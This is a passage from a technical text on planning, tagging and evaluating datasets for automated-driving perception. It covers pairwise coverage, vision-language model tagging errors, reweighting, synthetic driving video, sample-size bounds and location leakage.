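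condition cells. The dataset in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. Covering every cell for every class would take 74,304 images, even with only one image each and no duplicates. The exclusion of combinations that are not viable would reduce this number, but real recordings also contain many duplicates. The shortage that Hawkins reports is of a single value, heavy rain, which the developers remedy with synthetic images.

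A less demanding target had been available since 2020, when *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, applied a method from software testing to image datasets. They also worked at Bosch, and they too chose attributes that describe variation at the semantic level. The method, *t-way testing*, requires that for any *t* attributes, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. With *t* = 2, it is called pairwise testing.

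A small example shows why this saves so much. Three attributes with two values each have eight cells, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Adult |
| Day | Wet | Child |
| Night | Dry | Child |
| Night | Wet | Adult |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. Each test covers three pairs, and a test with ten attributes covers 45.

Gladisch and colleagues started from a simulated scene based on a Euro NCAP safety test, in which a child crosses at an intersection in front of a car. They described its variations with ten attributes. Time of day has four values and the condition of the street five. The sky has three, as does the road user's pose: pedestrian, jogger or cyclist. The other six attributes have two values each: fog, rain, reflections, shadows, adult or child, and high or low contrast with the background. This gives

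$$4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2^6 = 11{,}520$$

condition cells. They then added a physical constraint, that a wet or icy street always has reflections, which removed 2,304 cells and left 9,216.

The model has 321 permitted pairs of values. PICT, an open-source tool, covered them all with 21 tests. It could hardly have used fewer, because the five street conditions and four times of day alone form 20 pairs, and each test can contain only one of them. The number of tests rises quickly with *t*:

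| Values combined (*t*) | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

Each test is an abstract description, for example "day, no fog, dry street, cloudy, no rain, no reflections, shadows, child, on foot, high contrast". The team has to generate or record a matching image. Some attributes are much easier to control in a simulator, because a recording team can wait for rain but can't easily have a child in a low-contrast coat cross an icy street.

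### Using recordings that already exist

Few teams start with an empty dataset. Gladisch and colleagues had eight existing scenarios, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. PICT can generate tests for only the missing pairs. It added 15, for a total of 23, which is two more than starting from scratch would require.

To check whether random collection would do as well, they also drew random tests from the model, 100 times for each size of test set. Sets of 21 tests missed about 28.5 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about 3.2. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. Random collection therefore covers most pairs quickly but takes much longer to reach the last few.

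The gaps would probably be larger on real roads. The experiment drew values from the model directly, so icy streets came up often. If a city's streets are icy during 1% of driving and 20% of driving is at night, about 0.2% of random recordings would show an icy street at night, assuming ice is no more common at night. A set of 100 independent recordings would then have an 82% chance of missing this pair.

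Another experiment is more relevant to the Bosch proposal to let unspecified details vary. Gladisch and colleagues built a model of roads and lanes with 15 attributes and about 1.8 trillion cells, for which 420 tests covered all the pairs. They then added road friction as a sixteenth attribute with four values, as a team might after discovering that it matters. If all 420 earlier tests had used normal friction, the team would need 63 more. When friction instead varied at random across the earlier tests, nine of ten trials needed no extra tests and the other needed one.

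This gives some support to the idea that developers can leave details to chance and still have them in the data when they turn out to matter. But friction took one of four values at random in this experiment, whereas very low friction would be rare in real recordings. The team would also have to determine the friction in each old recording, which a camera image may not show.

### What pairwise coverage guarantees

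If a dataset has full pairwise coverage, every permitted pair of values in the model occurs in at least one of its images. These pairs include an icy street at night and a cyclist in fog. Combinations of three or more values may be missing. The small example with four tests has no child on a wet road at night. The ten-attribute model has 60 triples of time of day, street condition and sky, and 21 tests can contain at most 21 of them. Those tests cover about 0.2% of the 9,216 condition cells.

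Gladisch and colleagues justify focusing on pairs by citing studies of conventional software, including medical and spacecraft software, in which a single input or an interaction between two caused many of the errors. It is uncertain whether neural networks fail in the same way. For example, a pedestrian may be hard to detect when dusk, rain, a dark coat and a low sun combine, even if no two of these cause trouble.

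Conventional software also tends to fail every time it receives the faulty combination of inputs, so one test is enough to expose the error. A network may miss only one in ten cyclists in fog. The 21 tests contain each pair about three times on average. With one image per test, three images of cyclists in fog would have only a 27% chance of revealing this weakness. Since one abstract test corresponds to countless images, coverage of the description is a poor measure of variety within each cell. Gladisch and colleagues acknowledge that one semantic variation may need many images, especially for training.

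Pairwise coverage is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for showing that a dataset is good enough. If a pair of conditions is missing, the dataset definitely has a gap, and the tool can describe the recording that would fill it.

### Two public datasets

Gladisch and colleagues also measured the pairwise coverage of two public datasets. They lacked metadata detailed enough to include weather or light in either analysis, so they used the annotated classes instead, such as road, person, tunnel and bicycle. They treated each class as an attribute with two values, present or absent, and counted it as present if it filled at least 50 pixels.

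Cityscapes has 34 classes, which form 2,244 pairs of values. In principle, 13 images could cover them all. The 2,307 training images covered 89.8% of the pairs, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%. The validation set contained no tunnels, so developers could not use it to check how a network behaves in them.

Three of the classes, including the recording car itself, have the same value in every training image, and they account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from how the researchers recorded and labelled the images, and has little to do with the variety of the streets. Removing these classes would raise coverage to about 98% without any new images.

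The other dataset, Audi's A2D2, had 10,557 images. Gladisch and colleagues merged related labels, leaving 38 classes. The dataset covered 96.4% of 2,812 pairs. The missing pairs most often involved speed bumps, the recording car and dirt from rain.

A coverage percentage is therefore meaningful only with the list of attributes used to calculate it. Neither result shows whether the datasets contain enough rain, dusk or wheelchair users, which matter more at the intersection than poles or fences.

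### Tagging recordings automatically

To measure how well a dataset covers the attributes of an ODD, a team needs tags, which are labels that record the attribute values for each image or clip. Some tags can come from a map, a rain gauge or a light meter. For many others, somebody has to look at the images, which is expensive for 100,000 clips.

Vision-language models may offer a shortcut. They produce text from an image and a written instruction, so a team can ask about a new attribute without training a special network for it. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*. They chose 232 concepts related to ODDs, including road markings, signs, scenery, weather and conditions such as hard-to-read signs. For each concept, they selected ten images that showed it clearly, 2,320 in total, most taken in daylight.

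The measure was recall, the share of images for which the model named the correct concept:

| Model | All concepts | Markings | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Recall depended heavily on the instructions. When GPT-4o received all 232 concepts in one list, its recall was 0.40. Ünal and colleagues raised this to 0.73 by dividing the concepts among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, and giving each instructions for reasoning step by step. This lengthened the instructions from about 1,400 to 24,500 tokens (the units in which such models process text) per image. Asking the model to identify the type of road first and then choose from suitable concepts reduced recall to 0.22, because a mistake about the road affected every later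 choice.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so a team starting now should repeat the test before relying on these figures. The images were also easier than many real recordings because each showed its concept clearly.

Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a model that checks on its own, on board, whether the car is still within its ODD, because a missed condition could let the system drive where it is unsafe. They regard the models as usable offline, for example to check a route in advance, prepare compliance reports or supply conditions for simulations. A missed condition is less serious there, and people can correct the errors.

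### How tag errors distort coverage

Tagging a dataset is offline work, but errors still matter if the tags are evidence that the dataset is complete. Suppose a team has 100,000 clips and 1% of them, or 1,000, show a certain condition, such as worn lane markings. With a recall of 0.73, the model finds 730 of them. Ünal and colleagues could not measure false positives in this test, because each image had only one correct label even if it showed several concepts. Assume that the model wrongly tags 2% of the other 99,000 clips, which is 1,980. The result is

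$$730 + 1{,}980 = 2{,}710 \text{ tagged clips}$$

Only 27% of the tagged clips show the condition. The team would think it had nearly three times as many examples as it does, and 270 real examples would remain untagged.

The errors are worse for rare conditions, which are often the ones a team is looking for. False positives can hide the fact that a condition is missing from the dataset. If no clip showed worn markings, the same model would still wrongly tag 2,000, and a coverage tool that requires at least one example would report the condition as covered.

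Ünal and colleagues measured false positives in a separate test on Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street scenes with fewer and broader classes. Between 46% and 82% of the models' detections were correct. These figures do not apply directly to rare conditions, because the share of correct detections falls when there are fewer real examples to find, even if the rate of false alarms stays the same.

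If the team knows the recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$, it can estimate the true share $\pi$ of clips with the condition from the tagged share $q$:

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.0271 - 0.02}{0.73 - 0.02} = 0.01$$

But the estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in $f$. The team would calculate a share of 1.7% if it believed the false-positive rate was 1.5%, but 0.3% if it believed the rate was 2.5%. It also cannot use the formula to identify which clips show the condition.

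For completeness, having people check the tagged clips is more practical. They would review 2,710 clips instead of 100,000 and confirm 730 examples, probably enough to show that the dataset contains the required minimum. For representativeness, the team would also have to check some of the untagged clips. About 0.28% of those show the condition, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain roughly three examples, too few for a precise estimate.

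Checking the positive tags doesn't correct for the clips the model misses, which are unlikely to be a random selection. The model will probably find worn markings more easily in bright daylight than under a film of water at night. If the 730 confirmed clips become the test set for worn markings, the perception function will be tested mostly on easy examples. Missed tags also compound when a requirement concerns several attributes. If three attributes each have a recall of 0.73 and the errors are independent, only 39% of the clips that show all three get all three tags. Where an instrument can supply the value, the team can get tags that don't fail just because the image is hard to interpret.

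## What to plan and what to leave to chance when recording

A team that can tag its recordings by condition can also decide how many to make in each condition, but it has much less control over what the recordings show. A driver sent out on a rainy night records whatever coats, puddles and parked vans happen to be there. The Bosch proposal relies on this chance variation for the detail within the conditions that developers choose.

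### Recording rare conditions more often

The sum that links the two distributions keeps these contributions apart. For images alone, it reads

$$p(x) = \sum_w p(w)\, p(x \mid w)$$

Here $w$ is a condition cell, such as night with rain, and $x$ is an image. A dataset has its own versions of the two factors on the right, $q(w)$ for how often each condition occurs and $q(x \mid w)$ for how images are distributed within each condition. The team sets $q(w)$ by deciding, for example, how often to drive on rainy nights, and it hopes that $q(x \mid w)$ will match $p(x \mid w)$.

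If it does match, $q(w)$ can differ from $p(w)$ because the team can correct for the difference. Suppose night rain makes up 1% of driving but 20% of the test data, and the network misses 10% of pedestrians there and 1% elsewhere. The raw miss rate is

$$0.20 \times 10\% + 0.80 \times 1\% = 2.8\%$$

To estimate the rate on the road, the team gives each sequence the weight $p(w)/q(w)$. This is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 for night rain and 0.99/0.80 ≈ 1.24 for everything else. The reweighted miss rate is

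$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 1\% = 1.09\%$$

The extra recordings make the estimated miss rate for night rain much more precise. Of 10,000 independent test sequences in natural proportions, 100 would show night rain, and the standard error of the 10% miss rate would be 3 percentage points. With 2,000 night-rain sequences, it is 0.7 points. The overall miss rate becomes only slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.11 points instead of 0.10.

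Reweighting requires some recordings from every cell, since a weight cannot replace missing data. The team must also know $p(w)$. If night rain is really 2% of driving, the correct overall rate is 1.18%.

For training, the team may want to keep the extra influence of the rare condition. If night rain makes up 20% of the data instead of its natural 1%, a standard loss counts errors in night rain 20 times as much. Abrecht and colleagues call this an "adjusted exposure", a way to account for the severity of errors through the choice of samples. They also warn that adding data for under-represented cases may affect performance on other cases.

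### When the detail within a condition is wrong

Suppose half of the city's driving in night rain takes place on lit streets, where the network misses 4% of pedestrians, and half on unlit streets, where it misses 16%. The true miss rate in night rain is 10%. But the recording drivers prefer main roads, so 90% of the night-rain sequences come from lit streets. The team then measures

$$0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 16\% = 5.2\%$$

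Reweighting by cell cannot correct this error, which is in $q(x \mid w)$, because every night-rain sequence gets the same weight. If the team has tagged the street lighting, it can add lighting to the conditions, split the cell in two, give each half its proper weight and recover the 10%. If all the recordings came from lit streets, the team would have to drive again to record unlit ones.

Leaving a detail to chance works only if the detail is actually random. Drivers' habits are not random, and neither is a route that always starts at the same depot. A simple precaution is to list all the streets that meet the condition and pick the recording locations from that list at random.

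### Real streets, test tracks and generated images

Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in varied real situations "as opposed to on the test track or synthetic data generation". Their argument concerns $q(x \mid w)$ in the formula. A test track might have one kind of asphalt, one row of trees and a few dummies in the same clothes, so 300 crossings recorded there in the rain would give the team plenty of rain data but hardly any variety in clothing or backgrounds.

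This reasoning is sound within limits, but untested. A test track is better for some recordings, because nobody can ask a person to step in front of a moving vehicle on a public street. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, mention RailGoerl24, a railway dataset whose creators recorded safety-critical scenes on a closed test site so that evaluations could be repeated. Repeating a scene also helps isolate one influence, such as the colour of a coat. Abrecht and colleagues accept that random sampling is not always suitable for this.

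For synthetic data there is more evidence. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, tested a system developed at NVIDIA that generates driving videos in four steps:

1. It draws the lane lines, road edges, signs and boxes around vehicles from a labelled recording as a simple video, seen from the camera's position.
2. A language model rewrites a description of the original scene for different weather or another time of day, and a video model generates a new front-camera video from the drawing and the text.
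3. Another model adds the views from the other cameras.
4. A vision-language model discards videos with visible errors, such as vanishing objects. It removed 3% of them.

The generated video has the same layout as the original, so the original labels still apply. Ren and colleagues produced seven versions of each recording: morning, golden hour, night, sun, rain, snow and fog. In effect, the developers choose a new $w$, and the video model supplies an image from its own version of $p(x \mid w)$.

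The lane detector was trained on 2,000 real clips and tested on 2,800 others, also real. The table gives its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses lane markings or reports false ones. The image filters are simple pixel effects that imitate rain, fog and darkness. In the two lower rows, half the clips in each training pass were real and the other half were altered or generated.

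| Training data | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real clips and image filters | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Real and generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

The generated clips helped most in rain and fog, and they helped more than the filters. These gains were measured on real test data, which is evidence against rejecting all synthetic training data.

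The gains from generated clips shrank as Ren and colleagues added real clips. With one generated clip for every two real ones, the relative improvement in fog fell from 9.4% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. They attribute this to saturation and expect more varied descriptions to help. The gains would also shrink if the additional real clips already contained much of the variety that the generated ones had supplied.

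More generated data did not always help either. In vehicle detection on the Waymo Open Dataset, a score that accounts for distance errors rose from 0.446 to 0.459 with one generated clip for every two real ones, then fell to 0.439 with equal numbers. Generated laser-scanner data improved detection of buses and trucks but made detection of cars slightly worse. Differences this small may be partly due to chance in training, but they fit the warning from Abrecht and colleagues about side effects on other cases.

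In another experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on 1,000 real clips. Adding all their generated single-camera clips raised its average precision by 14.5 points. The generated clips used the layouts of about 52,000 other real recordings, so part of the gain came from training on many more real street layouts.

The video model also learned from about 20,000 hours of real driving, which NVIDIA selected for a suitable mix of traffic, weather and light. The unspecified details in its videos come from those recordings. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such models often handle rare events poorly because their training data contain so few. The fourth step does not solve this problem, because it can reject a video in which a car vanishes but cannot detect that a thousand plausible videos all show the same kind of puddle.

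Keeping the layout fixed also has a drawback, which is that road users don't react to the new weather. The language model is instructed to change the weather but not the actions, so traffic in generated snow moves as it did in the original recording. People who stroll across a sunny street in the recording also stroll in the generated rain. Real pedestrians hurry and put up umbrellas, and these details are part of $p(x \mid w)$.

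None of the published detection results concern pedestrians. The closest experiment tested a network that predicts the car's path directly from images, a type of network that Abrecht and colleagues' claim does not cover. Ren and colleagues added generated clips of pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns, which made up only 2% of the training set. The average error of the predicted path fell from 0.774 to 0.692 in scenes with vulnerable road users but barely changed overall.

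Synthetic data are most useful in training, for conditions with few real recordings. Training data can help even if their distribution is wrong, and the team can check whether they did by testing on real recordings. Synthetic test data don't allow this check. A network that misses 10% of pedestrians in real night rain might miss 5% in generated night rain, and the team could not detect the difference from the generated videos alone. The team can still use generated test scenes to find possible weaknesses and then investigate them on the road.

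### How many scenes each condition needs

The completeness requirement for the intersection left open the number *n* of sequences per condition. To choose it, the team can treat each sequence as one trial, which the network fails if it overlooks the pedestrian in more than one of five images. If the true failure rate is $m$, the probability of $n$ independent sequences without a failure is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

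$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 sequences, the team can claim a failure rate below 1% for that condition. For the 9,216 condition cells of Gladisch and colleagues' ten-attribute model, it would need

$$9{,}216 \times 300 \approx 2.8 \text{ million sequences}$$

A network that is good enough will often fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 sequences without a failure. Supporting the same claim takes about 474 sequences if the test permits one failure and about 630 if it permits two. With so many cells, some will also pass by luck. A network that fails in exactly 1% of sequences everywhere would pass in about 450 of the 9,216 cells.

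Nobody is likely to collect 2.8 million independent sequences with the required combinations of conditions. The team could instead take the 21 abstract tests that cover every pair of values and record each one in 300 different scenes. These 6,300 scenes would include every pair at least 300 times. But the result for cyclists in fog would depend on the few combinations that the tool happened to choose, and those combinations may be unusual on the road.

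Another is to use fewer, broader cells. Three levels of light, two road surfaces and three kinds of pedestrian make 18 cells and 5,400 sequences. This leaves more to chance within each cell, and the same formula gives the probability that a particular detail will appear. A detail that occurs in 1% of a cell's scenes, such as a pedestrian with a large umbrella, has a 95% probability of appearing at least once in 300 random scenes. For a detail that occurs in 0.1% of scenes, the probability is 26%.

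These figures make the Bosch proposal measurable. Random recording captures common details without anyone listing them, but becomes unreliable for details much rarer than $3/n$. A single appearance of a detail is also too little to measure how well the network handles it. If a rare detail is dangerous, the team has to identify it and look for it deliberately.

### Why neighbouring images and streets count less

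A camera that delivers 25 images a second records 300 images in 12 seconds, and all of them may show the same woman crossing the road. Statisticians allow for such repetition with an effective sample size. For $N$ images in sequences of $b$ images each, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (b-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same sequence. Twelve sequences of 25 images, with a correlation of 0.9, are worth about 13 independent images. If the network makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 23%. The calculation for 300 independent images would have given 1%.

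Separate drives may also be less independent than they look if they pass the same places. Abbaspour and colleagues list datasets that come only from the same streets, weather and traffic among the common violations of independence.

Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured the effect of repeated places on online mapping in two well-known datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In online mapping, a network uses current sensor data to draw the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car. The creators of both datasets had divided the recordings by time, but the cars kept returning to the same streets. In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the shares were 45.0% and 41.9%.

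Lilja and colleagues then divided both datasets by place, keeping the mix of districts similar. For nuScenes, which records weather and time of day, they also confirmed that both remained evenly distributed. They retrained existing mapping networks and scored them by mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100. The average score fell by more than 35 points on nuScenes and by 12 on Argoverse 2. The score of the best camera-only network on nuScenes fell from 72.7 to 26.2.

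One of their examples suggests why. A network trained on the original division correctly drew a road edge that was hidden in every camera image. It had apparently recognised the place and reproduced the map from its training data, which it could not have done on a new street.

Lilja and colleagues also trained a network on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by at most 0.7 points at new places. Counting frames would therefore have greatly overstated how much the extra data helped on new streets. The differences were smaller on Argoverse 2, and Lilja and colleagues suspect that its dense frames may help training a little, much as deliberate small changes to images do.

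The results do not transfer directly to pedestrian detection, because lane dividers stay in place while the people at an intersection will usually be different on a second drive. Lilja and colleagues consider it fair to split data by time for detecting moving objects. But the buildings, street lamps and crossing remain the same, so the network can still learn what is normal at that corner. A second drive on another evening is therefore more useful than a neighbouring frame, but less useful than a new intersection.

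How far apart the places should be depends on where the manufacturer claims the car can drive. When Lilja and colleagues tested the networks in cities that were not in the training data, the scores fell further. Different districts are a reasonable test for a car that will drive in only one city, but a manufacturer planning to sell the car in other cities needs test recordings from other cities.

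Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method that finds near-duplicates in the training and test sets by comparing compact fingerprints of the images. It should catch neighbouring frames but could easily miss images of the same street in different light, which the team can find by comparing GPS positions.

The bound of $3/n$ also assumes that the developers chose the network before seeing the test results. If they test 20 versions on the same 300 sequences and keep the best, some of that version's success may be luck. Abrecht and colleagues suggest a separate test set that the developers cannot access. They note that repeated testing can make the measured performance unreliable, though it does not necessarily lead developers to choose a worse network.

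### Planning a recording campaign

Kroth and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, describe how a team can plan where to record city driving by heavy trucks and trams, for which there are few datasets. They distinguish the *defined ODD*, which the vehicle has to handle, from the *recorded ODD*, which is everything the sensors have captured. The team uses the difference between the two to decide where to drive next.

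They describe both with the six-layer model, adding the vehicle and the scenarios, and rate how easily a team can plan each part. The examples in the table come from the intersection.

| Part of the description | How easy to plan | External source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors | Very easy | None needed | Height of the camera |
| Road network and signs | Very easy | OpenStreetMap | A crossroads with a pedestrian crossing |
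| Roadside structures | Easy | OpenStreetMap | A row of buildings |
| Digital information | Easy | None | Traffic-light signals sent by radio |
| Weather and light | Moderate | Open-Meteo | Rain at dusk |
| Moving objects | Hard | None | A wheelchair user |
| Temporary changes | Hard | None | Roadworks on the pavement |
| Scenarios | Hard | None | A woman stepping off the kerb |

Kroth and colleagues warn that OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, may be out of date. They also warn that the weather service Open-Meteo calculates past weather with models, so its data may not match what the vehicle experienced. A rain gauge on the car would be more reliable for tagging, but only the weather service helps the team decide in advance when to drive. Digital information is easy to record with preparation but usually impossible to recover afterwards.

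The campaign begins with the scenarios that matter for the vehicle, which for trucks include roundabouts, narrow intersections, low bridges and tram crossings. To see what existing datasets contain, Kroth and colleagues then extracted the GPS positions from nuScenes and from TruckScenes, a dataset recorded with a truck in Bavaria, and looked up the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap. They found four roundabouts in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes.

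Next they searched for recording locations within 10 kilometres of Luisenplatz, a square in the centre of Darmstadt. The area has 19,981 road segments. After excluding roads closed to trucks, they found 66 segments marked as roundabouts. The map often divides a roundabout into several segments, so these made up 33 roundabouts. They also found 49 tram crossings, most of them in the neighbouring town of Griesheim.

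The 33 roundabouts are only possible recording locations, whereas those in the two datasets have already been recorded, so the comparison does not establish that the new dataset will have more variety. The search does give the team a complete list of roundabouts to work through, apart from errors in the map. The search for narrow intersections was less complete because it could include only those for which volunteers had entered the width of both roads. Some of the roads were about 2.5 metres wide, slightly less than the legal maximum of 2.55 metres for a truck.

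Kroth and colleagues then drive to the chosen places, compare the new recordings with the defined ODD and plan further drives to record what is missing. They repeat this until they consider the coverage adequate. They have published a sample of the recordings, but have not yet tested whether a network trained on them performs better.

Teams rely on luck during the drives for the hard parts of the description. A team can sometimes improve its chances by driving past a school when lessons end or past a hospital where wheelchair users are common. But this changes $q(x \mid w)$ as well as $q(w)$. For example, wheelchair users outside a hospital may be more likely to have somebody pushing them than those at an ordinary intersection. The team should therefore look for wheelchair users in several kinds of place, and keep some randomly chosen routes to check for what it would otherwise miss.

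The choice of vehicle involves a similar compromise. A truck's camera is higher than a car's, so its images show the same intersection from a different angle. Kroth and colleagues warn that this may make it harder to reuse perception software developed for cars. Abrecht and colleagues see a possible benefit, since images from other cameras or mounting positions can make training data more varied and test a network's robustness. Truck recordings could supplement the example car's training set, but they should not be used to measure its miss rate.

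### Collecting at the lowest cost

Every additional scene costs money for driving, storage and annotation. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) reports that annotating 100,000 driving images for segmentation could take 170 to 460 days of work. The paper treats the size of a dataset as an investment decision. In its example, a start-up has five years to develop an object detector that reaches a target score. Each image costs about \$1, and missing the target costs \$1,000,000 in lost profit.

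The start-up doesn't know in advance how many images it will need. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that $q$ images are enough, $c$ the cost of an image and $P$ the penalty for missing the target. If it already has $q_0$ images and can collect only once, the expected cost is

$$c\,(q - q_0) + P\,\bigl(1 - F(q)\bigr)$$

The start-up should keep collecting images as long as the next one reduces the expected penalty by more than it costs. With a price of \$1 per image and a penalty of \$1,000,000, each image must reduce the probability of failure by more than one in a million.

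Suppose the best estimate is 500,000 images, with a normally distributed uncertainty of 100,000. Collecting exactly that many would fall short half the time. The cheapest plan is to collect about 666,000, which leaves a 5% risk of falling short. With a penalty of \$10,000,000, the cheapest plan would be to collect about 772,000, which leaves a 0.3% risk.

To estimate $F$, Mahmood and colleagues train the network on larger and larger parts of the existing data and fit many possible curves to the scores. Each curve gives a different estimate of how much data is needed, and the spread between the estimates represents the uncertainty. If the team collects data in several rounds, it repeats the calculation after each round and stops when it reaches the target. In experiments with classification, segmentation and detection, the method roughly halved the risk of missing the target compared with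 extrapolating from a single curve.

The method can also handle several sources whose images differ in cost, such as common and rare classes or real and synthetic images. A team could treat night rain as an expensive source and dry daylight as a cheap one. But the method uses a single target score on a fixed validation set. If night rain makes up only 1% of that set, the cheapest way to reach the target may be to collect more daylight images. The team would have to give night rain more weight in the score or set a separate target for it.

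Abbaspour and colleagues describe planning drives as a sequence of decisions that should cover as many combinations of required conditions as possible in the fewest kilometres. One drive over a tram crossing at dusk in the rain can help meet several requirements at once. Taken literally, this goal favours a short loop past the same convenient crossing every wet evening, which would fill many combinations with scenes from one place. Counting each place only once per condition means the team has to drive further, but they record the different streets that the sample-size calculation assumes.

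## What the description leaves out and how the gaps are found

A recording plan can fill only the gaps that can be seen from its description. A team can record on every street on its list in every permitted kind of weather, and the finished car may still fail because of something the list left out.

### Car size as a missing attribute

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) took a detector trained on data from one country and tested it on data from another. The detector uses laser-scanner data to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. Its training data came from KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in clear weather during the day. One of the test sets was the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco.

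A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box, measured by volume, was above 0.7. On fully visible cars within 30 metres, the detector trained on data from Germany had an average precision of 11.9 out of 100. The same kind of detector trained on Waymo's data reached 85.3.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the gap to the size of the detected boxes. When they gave each box the true dimensions of the car, without moving or turning it, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1, which closes 89% of the gap. The detector had found most of the American cars but had drawn boxes sized for German cars around them. A laser scanner sees a car from one side only, so the detector has to estimate the hidden dimensions from the cars in its training data. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup more than 5 metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 metres.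 Anyone reading the two ODDs would probably suspect the weather, the darkness or the laser scanners, since the datasets also differ in all of these.

The scoring exaggerates the failure somewhat. A box that is 12% too small in each dimension has an IoU of $0.88^3 = 0.68$ and counts as an error, although it is in the right place. Measured from above, which ignores height, the same box scores $0.88^2 = 0.77$ and counts as correct. The German detector scored 45.2 on this measure. But a box that is a metre too short can still be dangerous, because the planner may treat occupied road as free.

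An ODD that lists "cars and light trucks" fits both Karlsruhe and Phoenix, so comparing the two descriptions would not have revealed this difference. Once developers know about it, they can add vehicle size to their attributes and get the figures from registration offices or sales statistics. Wang and colleagues tried this using only the average sizes. They stretched the cars in the German data, both the boxes and the laser points inside them, by the difference between the two averages and trained the detector further, which raised the score to 53.3.

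### Averages that hide a weak group

Even a listed attribute can be too coarse. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives an ODD for automated parking in which the single value "twilight" covers 0.0011 to 10.8 lux. The brightest twilight is nearly 10,000 times as bright as the darkest, so a camera could work well at one end of the range and fail at the other.

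Wang and colleagues measured a weakness that does not show up in a respectable average. The table gives the average precision of two detectors, each tested on data from the region where it was trained.

| Distance of the cars | Trained and tested on KITTI | Trained and tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to 70 m | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| 0 to 30 m | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| 30 to 50 m | 51.4 | 68.8 |
| 50 to 70 m | 12.0 | 41.1 |

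The detectors look equally good overall, but beyond 50 metres one scores more than three times as high as the KITTI detector. Wang and colleagues suspect that KITTI has too few labelled cars at that distance. With the illustrative braking values used for the example car, it needs 52 metres to stop from 80 km/h on a dry road, so it depends on detections in the range where the KITTI detector is weakest. This weakness matters much less at 50 km/h.

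Distance is easy to check because it can be calculated from the annotated boxes. A weak group is harder to find when no label separates it from the rest, a problem researchers call *hidden stratification*. Suppose 5% of the adults in the cell "adult on foot, night, wet road" are pushing bicycles, and the network misses 20% of them but only 1% of everyone else. The miss rate for the cell is 1.95%, within a limit of 3%, and the team cannot score the people with bicycles separately because nobody has tagged them. Abrecht and colleagues cite an analysis of synthetic images in which the attributes of a generated pedestrian strongly affected whether a detector found her, so detection rates can differ widely within the class "pedestrian".

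### Streets that change and events too rare to record

A description that was correct when the developers wrote it can also be wrong two years later. Abrecht and colleagues mention changes on several time scales: the seasons, the ageing of sensors, fashion and new technology. For example, a network may label riders of electric scooters as pedestrians, and a test set collected before the scooters appeared will not reveal the error.

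Suppose the network misses 2% of pedestrians and 20% of scooter riders. If scooter riders go from none to 5% of the people it has to detect, its true miss rate rises from 2% to 2.9%. Developers who keep using a test set recorded before the scooters arrived will still measure 2%.

Rare events are a problem even on streets that don't change, because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, such as an overturned lorry or a sofa on the road, and each happens once in 10 million kilometres. Any one of them is negligible, but together they occur once every 1,000 kilometres. A dataset of 100,000 kilometres would contain only about 100 of the 10,000 kinds. The car would then meet a kind of event missing from its data about every 1,010 kilometres, compared with every 1,000 kilometres if no data had been recorded.

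Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, relate this problem to a US investigation of almost a dozen crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles with flashing lights. They argue that perception systems learn mainly from normal driving and have few chances to learn from such scenes. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the software involved in the crashes.

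### School buses and flooded roads

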